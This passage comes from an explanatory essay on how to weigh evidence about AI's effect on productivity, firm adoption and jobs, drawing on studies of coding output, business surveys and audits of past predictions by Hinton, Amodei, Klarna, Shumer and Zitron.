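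speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its former time, which makes it 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 1.43 times faster.

| Share of time AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
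| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

A founder who builds apps alone may be close to the bottom row, and a programmer at a bank may be close to the top row. They could post very different but accurate accounts of the same agent.

The formula assumes that the rest of the project takes as long as before, but AI could make it slower or faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 for coding, 20 for review and testing, and 50 for everything else. If AI cuts coding to three days but the extra code doubles the time for review and testing, the project takes 93 days, which is only 1.08 times faster. If AI cuts coding to three days and instead makes everything else, including review and testing, 1.5 times faster, the project takes about 50 days, which is twice as fast. A modest speedup across all the work can therefore help a company more than a much larger one in coding alone.

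### What fills the rest of the time

Review is often where the extra work piles up. If changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to check, a standard result from queueing theory is that

average time in review = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer who can check ten changes a day and receives eight will return each one after half a day on average. If AI raises the number she receives by 19%, to 9.5 a day, the average delay quadruples to two days. If she receives more than ten a day, the queue grows until somebody adds reviewers or lowers the standard.

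Other delays have little to do with how fast anybody works. A lawyer is responsible for a brief she signs, so she still has to read it even if AI drafted it quickly. Notice periods and public consultations have minimum lengths that software can't shorten. A hospital that wants to buy an AI agent has to find out where patients' data will go and who is liable for mistakes. By the time it signs the contract, the supplier may have replaced the model.

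Training takes time before it saves any. A worker who takes a 20-hour course makes up the time in 20 weeks if it then saves her an hour a week, but in two and a half weeks if it saves her eight hours a week.

Redesigning the work itself can take the longest. The usual historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand along the shafts. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

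Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some energy but left the work organised as before. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order materials moved, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Productivity in American manufacturing rose quickly in the 1920s.

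Electrification shows that a technology can work well for decades before most organisations get much out of it. But those 40 years are a poor guide to how long AI will take, because factory owners had working steam engines and expensive buildings that they didn't want to scrap, whereas an office can use AI through the computers it already has. People also choose electrification as their example because it was slow, which is selection bias again.

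### A company that asked for twice the output

The most detailed study of one organisation's experience with AI is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending on AI coding tools.

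The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. In their preferred estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and most of the gain came later, as people used it more.

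Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so even 1.46 is uncertain. When He and colleagues tried other statistical methods, the average effect of adoption over the whole period ranged from about 14% to 42%, and one of the lower estimates was not statistically significant.

The developers apparently wrote more software. Although a target for pull requests gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks don't measure what the additional software was worth.

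Review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It coped mainly by handing review to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse. That share doesn't capture design faults that make software harder to change, which would take longer to appear.

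The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI caused the increase from about 30 pull requests to 44, that is roughly $60 per extra pull request, not counting staff time. This is cheap compared with an engineer's salary, so the cost of the tool did not limit the gain.

Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12% and not statistically significant. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper limit than an industry average. The gain is still large, and it is strong evidence against the view that AI does nothing for organisations. But they measured code rather than sales or profit, so customers may have noticed very little.

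### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers store their code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many of the apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The gain shrank at nearly every step towards a finished product:

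| What they counted | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. A developer who reports a large increase in the lines of code she produces and a manager who reports a much smaller increase in releases could be describing the same team.

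Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra effort). If code and effort have equal weight, the formula for one stage is

output = ((code⁻³ + effort⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

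If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Amdahl's law implies a similar limit. The limit rises if AI also takes over some of the human effort, as it did with review at He's company.

The 180% is also an average of each developer's percentage gain, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time programmer. The agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Adding up the commits of all four quarters gives a rise of only about 70% in the total, which is what an employer pays for, compared with an average rise of 109% per developer.

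Busy people may be more likely to try new tools, which could exaggerate the effect of AI. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in their commits. Even if busyness explains all of that increase, most of the AI effect remains.

Finally, they looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor, or users take a while to find the good ones, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might save a lot of money without anything appearing in an app store.

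A similar pattern appears in data from CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams. In an article for O'Reilly, two practitioners report that activity across thousands of teams rose by 59%, while the median team got 7% less work into its main branch, the version it ships from. The median can fall while the total rises if a few teams account for most of the growth, so these figures don't mean that AI made teams in general deliver less.

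### How many firms use AI?

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% said they had. By early October 2026 the share was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the official figures.

Most businesses are small, so this figure understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably did so without their employer's knowledge.

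Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because they ask different firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses that use the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put use among small businesses at 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The figure was 86% among graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small firms, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but only 18% of those users had fully integrated AI into their core operations. People can therefore cite accurate figures to argue either that adoption is nearly complete or that it has barely begun.

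Survey wording also affects measured AI adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted both series. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Part of that increase came from the change of wording, but the share still grew fast under the new wording alone, reaching 40.7% by October.

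Sceptics can misread the series too. In September 2025, an investment firm charted the same data under a title announcing a downward trend, after adoption by large firms had dipped from about 14% to 12%. On 19 October 2026, the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, so the next jump or dip will also be hard to interpret.

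Firms have been quite good at predicting their own AI adoption. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use in June was in line with that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The October figure was slightly above that range.

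### Do firms make more money?

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those who use AI in their jobs, 80% said it had improved their own productivity. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. But only 37% of all respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as the previous year.

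Tinkoff and colleagues also describe a group of "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and call its value significant. They make up about 6% of respondents, unchanged from 2025. Nearly three-quarters of them report redesigning how work gets done because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. That fits the history of electrification, but Tinkoff and colleagues selected this group by its reported success, so the survey can't show that redesign caused the success. A profitable company may have more money to spend on redesign. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies around AI.

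All these figures are opinions, mostly those of senior people. Of the respondents who answered the question about their own use, 72% were senior managers or executives. They may see the accounts, but may know less than their staff about whether a tool works. In a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by the consulting firm Section, two-thirds of ordinary employees said AI saved them at most two hours a week, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox*, which reports these results, suggests that some executives are fooling themselves, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Executives' jobs may also involve more of the email and slides that AI handles well.

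Platformer also cites a survey of 4,454 chief executives by the accountancy firm PwC, in which 12% said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, and 56% said they were getting no benefit from it. The executives answered around the beginning of 2026, so the results reflect the tools of 2025.

Individual gains may not become gains for the company. An employee who saves two hours a week may leave work earlier, which benefits her but doesn't show up in the company's accounts. She may also use the time to do work that nobody needed, or send colleagues longer documents that take them two hours to read. Platformer mentions a study by the software company Workday in which reviewing AI's output cancelled out much of the time employees reported saving.

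### Executives' claims about code

Executives often report what share of their company's code AI writes. In October 2024, for example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Such a figure is better evidence than a guess from memory because the company can count the code. But it is still an anecdote about one firm, which chose what to measure and when to publish the result.

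The share of code written by AI measures who typed the code, but not how long people spent on instructions and checking, whether the company wrote more software in total, or whether the software was any good. The share can also be very high while the benefit is modest. If the developers in Demirer's study kept writing as many lines as before and AI wrote the rest of the 17.3-fold total, AI's share would be 94%, while releases rose by 30%. At He's company, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests in the month when it raised output by an estimated 46%.

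The opposite mistake is to assume that a high share of AI-written code means very little. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the summary published with their data, this had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. But the study appeared in January 2026 and doesn't cover the agents that came later. The results from He's company suggest that the effect has since grown a lot, at least where conditions are good.

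An executive who reports the share of code written by AI would also have to report how long it takes to get from a request to a working feature, and how that compares with two years ago, to give evidence of how fast the organisation works.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

When a chief executive announces that AI has made 1,000 jobs unnecessary, the number of jobs is usually reliable, but the stated reason is not. The company might have cut the same jobs because of weak sales or overhiring, and investors generally prefer AI as the explanation. It might also have cut them because of what it expects AI to do later, as many executives in the survey Olson cited had.

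"AI layoffs" can also refer to dismissing people for not using AI. He and his colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Those engineers lost their jobs because of AI, but nobody had shown that AI could do their work.

Announcements also miss some real effects, because companies rarely announce a decision not to hire. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey in which small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid somebody off. If that holds more widely, counting layoffs will understate how much work AI has taken over.

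Executives have expected too much. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had, and the pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered in both years. Now 39% expect a reduction over the next year. If that is too high by the same factor, about 17% will report one in 2027, though a single comparison is weak evidence that the factor will stay the same.

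Answers about jobs also depend on how the question is worded. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 5% of owners who use AI had added positions because of it, 6% had cut some, and 84% had changed nothing. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 47% of small businesses said AI was creating jobs. Both surveys cover American small businesses in 2026, so the results probably differ because of who took part and what they thought "creating jobs" meant.

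Payroll records would be better evidence than any of these statements, because they show whom firms employ and when they stop hiring young workers. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy, for example by comparing similar jobs that AI affects to different degrees.

### The case for fast change

People who expect organisations to change quickly can accept the points above about slow reviews and old habits, and still argue that established companies don't have to change if new ones replace them. A company that starts with agents has no old software, no committees and no staff to retrain. The difference between old and new code at He's company is some evidence for this. If such companies had 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 32% after five years, even if no established firm improved. Reports of tiny companies with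 enormous revenue are weak support, though, because they omit how many similar companies were started, and most start-ups fail with or without agents.

Adoption may also be cheaper than it was for earlier technologies. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, but a company may need no new systems to use an agent that can operate ordinary software through the screen. AI can write the code that connects one old program to another, and explain it to new staff. It is also changing how some companies spend money, not just how individuals work. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because coding agents could build it in-house.

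Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $9 billion in 2025, according to Platformer, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that it had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. Companies don't usually pay that much for a product they don't find useful. But revenue measures what customers spend, and some of them are still experimenting, so it is much weaker evidence that their own output has risen than that they are adopting AI rapidly.

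Finally, official data may lag behind actual changes in firms. A survey question that asks only whether a firm uses AI misses increases in use among firms that already do. He's company would have answered yes both when it spent $42 per developer and when it spent $856. Gains show up in profit figures later still, because a company pays for training and reorganisation before it benefits.

### The case for slow diffusion

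The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, the adoption of those products, and the wider reorganisation that lets a society benefit from them. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up that reorganisation. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

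Organisations change slowly for reasons other than inertia. Where mistakes are dangerous, they have to learn from experience in real conditions, and they can't get that experience quickly without taking the risks they want to avoid. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years of driving in real traffic, and better software did not remove that need. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so nobody can simply give it to a model. Laws and professional rules are slow to change too.

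The evidence so far fits this view in several respects. McKinsey's profit figures stayed flat while use grew. At He's company, managers were willing and access to AI was unlimited, but doubling the output of code still took ten months. Similarly, companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but the investments paid off only after a delay, once the companies had reorganised their work.

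However, one would also expect flat profits over a single year early in a fast change. Decades may be too long an estimate for work that is digital, easy to check and lightly regulated, such as much of programming. At He's company, AI reviewed more of the code than people did within months of the announcement, which shows that a bottleneck can ease quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was ordinary business software, and that a hospital or an aircraft manufacturer would not (and should not) do the same.

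The two sides' most useful disagreement is about where the gains come from. If they come mainly from better models, a company gets most of the benefit as soon as a new model appears, but if they come from practice and reorganisation, every company has to go through its own slow process. The two software studies suggest different answers. In the study by He and colleagues, output at one company rose with accumulated use, although they could not separate this from the effect of new models. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These users' gains fell and levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that the model mattered more than practice. But they were individual early adopters working on public projects, and most didn't have to wait for a company's review queue.

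### Which observations would settle it?

Some results over the next year or two would be much more likely under one view than the other:

| Observation | Expected if change is fast | Expected if change is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Releases compared with code | Releases catch up with the growth in commits | The gap stays about as wide |
| Old software and old firms | Gains approach those in new ones | Gains stay small until firms reorganise |
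| Firms that adopt late | They match early adopters within weeks | They take as long as early adopters did |
| Profit | The share of firms reporting an effect rises well above 37% | It creeps up over many years |
| Firms built around agents | They take large shares of established markets | They stay in software and a few other niches |
| Regulated work | AI takes over checks that people now do | People keep checking, and the queue limits output |

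More users, more code and more announcements are missing from the table because both sides expect them.

The share of firms reporting profits from AI could rise because reporting none becomes embarrassing, so financial accounts would be more convincing than surveys. A start-up's revenue per employee may be very high because it pays outside contractors or spends heavily on computing. To compare firms built around agents with others, researchers should choose the firms when they are founded and follow them all, including those that close.

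A large employer could also test the question directly. If 40 departments wanted agents, it could draw lots to decide which 20 get them this year and which 20 wait until next year. It would then compare the two groups' costs, mistakes and time from a customer's request to a finished result, including time that other departments spend on extra checking. If individuals in the first group reported working twice as fast but requests took only 5% less time, the employer would know that most of the individual gains were being lost before they reached customers. However, the waiting departments may start using AI on their own, as many employees already have, and the comparison would then understate the agents' effect.

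## How have predictions made from such reports turned out?

Some predictions about AI and work are now old enough to check. To score one fairly, a reader needs its exact wording, the date by which it should come true, and a rule, chosen before that date, for deciding whether it did. "AI will transform law" has no date or rule. An enthusiast and a sceptic would have to agree about the result of a prediction that has both, such as "By the end of 2027, at least half of the 20 largest American law firms will employ fewer junior lawyers than in 2025."

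The reader also needs a list of predictions that wasn't compiled from memory, because people mostly remember spectacular successes and failures. For his 2022 review of long-range predictions, the programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and took predictions that were old enough to judge. The annual State of AI Report fixes its list in advance by ending each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the next edition grades. Of 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

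The people who make those forecasts also grade them, which can greatly affect the measured accuracy. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often cite an 86% accuracy rate for his predictions. Luu writes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026) that he checked the same predictions and found that 7% were right.

If a forecaster gives probabilities, a standard way to score them is the Brier score. For each prediction, the penalty is

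(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% has an average penalty of 0.25, and lower is better. The score is easy to improve by adding predictions that can hardly fail, as Luu points out. Suppose a pundit is 99.9% sure of ten bold claims and all ten are wrong. His average penalty is 0.998, almost the worst possible. If he adds 90 near-certainties, such as that a company will either cover its costs or have to find more money, his average falls to 0.10. He now looks much better than a coin, although he was wrong about everything that people wanted to know.

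Four claims show that the same prediction can turn out very differently for AI capability than for jobs or firms. They are famous cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such predictions come true.

| Claim | Due | Capability | Jobs and firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will outdo radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong for 2021, and true by 2025 only of narrow tasks | Wrong |
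| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Almost certainly wrong for code in general | Right so far that programmers would still have work to do |
| Klarna, February 2024: its assistant does the work of 700 agents | Already true, it said | Plausible for volume, too optimistic about quality | Profit estimate impossible to check from outside |
| Shumer, February 2026: the capability for massive disruption could arrive | End of 2026 | Too vague to score | No date given |

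### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives a slightly paraphrased version in which he added that it might take ten years, a qualification many retellings leave out. The ten years would end in November 2026.

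The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience when Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images and said hospitals should stop training people to do it. Gans found the argument compelling, because deep learning had recently become very good at recognising images and reading scans looked like a similar task. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and didn't object. Gans now separates the prediction, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the recommendation about training, which wasn't.

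Even the prediction about capability did badly. Gans quotes an article by Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models in 2025 detected a single finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of models, and ask each one the right question, to cover even a modest part of a day's work. AI did well where developers had plenty of clean data, but they often lacked it. This evidence stops a year before Hinton's outer deadline, so the ten-year version of his prediction is still open, though a great deal would have had to change in that year.

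The prescription was wrong. In 2025, American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, not adjusted for inflation, according to Mousa. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the 2025 average at $571,000. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

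One reason is that diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. They also oversee scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach. By Amdahl's law, a system that made every diagnosis instantly would make a radiologist only 1.5 times as fast. Regulators also require new approval when a company retrains a model, and insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients.

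Radiologists train for so long that Hinton's advice depended on a forecast much further ahead than five years. A doctor who wrote about his remark in The New Republic in 2024 was in the third year of college when Hinton made it, and was still in residency eight years later. To advise such a student, Hinton would have had to know how many radiologists hospitals would need from the mid-2020s onwards.

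In 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He may be right about the direction, but almost any prediction is hard to prove wrong if its deadline is ignored, and a student deciding what to study in 2016 needed to know the timing.

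Gans calls radiologists a canary in the coal mine because their job looked more exposed to AI than most. He thinks its survival should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers elsewhere. It is some evidence for that, but if approval rules and insurers protected radiologists, as he argues, then translators and call-centre workers, who have no such protection, could still be displaced.

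### Amodei on code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at a public event that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported "the code" as "all the code produced", and dropped the "may" in a photo caption, which read that AI would be writing all code in a year.

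The first deadline passed on 10 September 2025, and whether he was right depends on whose code he meant. For code in general, he was almost certainly wrong. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Their estimate predates the newer agents, but the share would have had to triple very quickly to reach 90%. He was closer for his own company, where Kwa's figures show that AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025, though possibly well short of 90%.

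A month after the second deadline, 10 March 2026, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which was unusually keen on AI. That is close to Amodei's "essentially all", but he said only that this "may" happen, so he couldn't have been wrong.

He was more careful about jobs than the headlines suggested. He said programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. As long as such tasks remained, he expected AI to make people more productive, which fits the results of the study by He and colleagues. He also said AI would eventually take over these tasks in every industry, but he gave no date, so that prediction can't be scored.

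In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted how far ahead coding would be. A margin of a year or two is reasonable for a decade-long trend, but it is several times as long as the three to six months he gave in March 2025. The difference would have mattered to a company that had reorganised its software team based on that forecast.

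At the same event he made a bolder prediction that is easier to score. He said that in two, three or maybe four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work, including tasks that take months. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. The four years end in March 2029. At 75%, his Brier penalty will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. Somebody would still have to decide beforehand what counts as the intelligence of a Nobel Prize winner, but people can test whether a model can do remote work that takes months.

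### Klarna's assistant

Klarna announced its AI customer service assistant's first-month results on 27 February 2024. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* reproduces the announcement. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and had their problems solved in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna estimated the assistant would add $40 million to its profit in 2024. OpenAI, which supplied the model, lists the same figures on its website.

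This was better evidence than most testimonials because Klarna could count the conversations. The figure of 700 agents is harder to interpret. To handle 2.3 million conversations in 21 eight-hour working days, 700 agents would each have to finish one every three minutes. If conversations with people took 11 minutes and each agent helped one customer at a time, the work would need about 2,500 agents. 700 agents would be enough only if they handled three or four chats at once, or if much of the 11 minutes was waiting time.

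The satisfaction scores are also hard to compare, because the assistant probably gets most of the simple questions, leaving people with the angry customers and the complicated refunds. If so, equal scores would not mean that the assistant could handle the harder cases as well as people do.

Investors reacted quickly to the announcement, and shares in Teleperformance, which runs call centres, fell sharply, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna itself stopped hiring for more than a year. According to Fisher's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* (2025), it also suggested that AI could help it cut its staff by more than half. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that AI "can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do".

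Three months later Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that it would invest in human support. This contradicts his February claim. But Klarna had not abandoned AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it was still not replacing employees who left, except for freelance customer service agents. Siemiatkowski had clarified his remarks by 20 May, according to *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025).

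Klarna's original figure of 700 was a measure of workload, and the people it sought in 2025 were freelancers, although sceptics often say that the company replaced 700 workers with a chatbot and then had to hire them back. "Lower quality" is one executive's description, and he gave no figure, so it is no better evidence of how far the service declined than his earlier enthusiasm was of how good it had been.

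Outsiders can't check whether the assistant added $40 million to Klarna's profit in 2024, because the company's accounts don't show what the profit would have been without it. The suggestion about halving the staff is also hard to test, because it was only that Klarna "could" do so, and a company that doesn't replace people who leave will shrink whether or not AI does their work.

### Shumer's deadline

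Shumer's end-of-2026 deadline applied only to the capability for massive disruption, which he said "could be here" by then. The small number of companies that had cut staff because of AI by late 2026 is therefore not evidence against his prediction.

His claim about capability can't be scored either, even with only weeks of the year left. If "massive disruption" requires AI to do most of the projects that freelancers sell, it is nowhere near happening, since Claude Fable 5 managed 15.8% of those in the Remote Labor Index. If it requires AI to change how a software company works, that had happened at He's company by April. Two fair judges could disagree about the same evidence on 31 December. Even if both decided that the disruption had not happened, his claim would not be wrong, because he wrote only that it "could" happen.

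He made a firmer prediction elsewhere, telling readers they could be "almost certain" that within six months AI would do near-perfect work on anything it could already half do. That deadline passed in August 2026. One of his examples was giving AI a messy spreadsheet and having it build a financial model. GPT-6 Astra, released after the deadline, has the top score on Snorkel AI's test of this kind of work, at only 15.8%. The test is hard, and AI probably does much better at building an ordinary budget. But "almost certain" leaves little room for exceptions, so the prediction was wrong as a general rule.

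His prediction that the models of February 2026 would be obsolete within a year looks likely to come true, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both replaced theirs several times by September. Until 2031, nobody can rule out his estimate of one to five years for other professions.

### A sceptic's record

Sceptics also make dated predictions. One of the most widely cited sceptics is Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter. Luu audited Zitron's record in 2026 after seeing a Reddit post that listed his failed predictions. The post was in a forum for people who want faster AI progress, and Luu suspected that its author might have chosen the worst ones.

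Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking specifically for right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test, or that could hardly fail. The Reddit post had listed one prediction as wrong because OpenAI did not collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise more. He left the prediction out because a loss-making company has few other choices.

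Nearly all the remaining predictions were wrong. When Google forecast 500 million users for its Gemini assistant by the end of 2025, Zitron called the number so unrealistic that somebody should lose their job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. He suggested that the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, and it then sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

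Zitron's predictions about capability were no more accurate. In 2024 he argued that AI had reached its limit because models would keep making things up just as often. Luu replies that it was clear even then that a program could catch many such errors, for example by running a model's code and returning it to the model until the tests passed. In January 2026, when many programmers were reporting a leap in capability, Zitron wrote that models were basically the same as a year earlier.

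Luu says he has no strong position for or against AI progress, though he has repeatedly said that people underestimate how many jobs AI could replace. He discloses that he owns index funds and small investments in start-ups, doesn't work for an AI company, and once failed a phone interview at one. His past reviews suggest that he judges people on their records. He found most futurists badly wrong, including optimists about technology, but gave the programmer Steve Yegge a good score.

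He admits most of the audit's weaknesses. He did it on four hours' sleep, calls much of what he read "nonsense", and expects his post to contain several errors. He had two AI models check it, and he corrected one item after publication when a reader showed that Zitron had probably meant a different model. Nobody scored the predictions independently, and ChatGPT may tend to pick predictions that people have already argued about. These faults could change the exact score but are unlikely to turn so many misses into a good record.

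After November 2025, Luu found hardly any Zitron predictions he could score, because they had no testable outcome or were not yet due. Zitron had written that attaching dates to predictions was not very useful. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* quotes him telling Vanity Fair that, without all the "insane financialization", large language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. No sales figure could refute that, because he can always attribute any sales above that to financialization, and Shumer's claim about what "could" happen is just as hard to refute.

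Zitron has made wrong predictions, but so have AI enthusiasts. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%.

### Experts and benchmarks

Forecasters without an audience to please can also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so a few extreme sceptics can't explain the result.

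Executives, by contrast, have overestimated how quickly AI would cut jobs. In McKinsey's surveys, more than twice as many expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year as later reported that it had. Models can improve faster than researchers expect while firms change more slowly than their managers expect. Experts' underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore a reason to raise forecasts for the next benchmark, but a much weaker reason to predict earlier layoffs.

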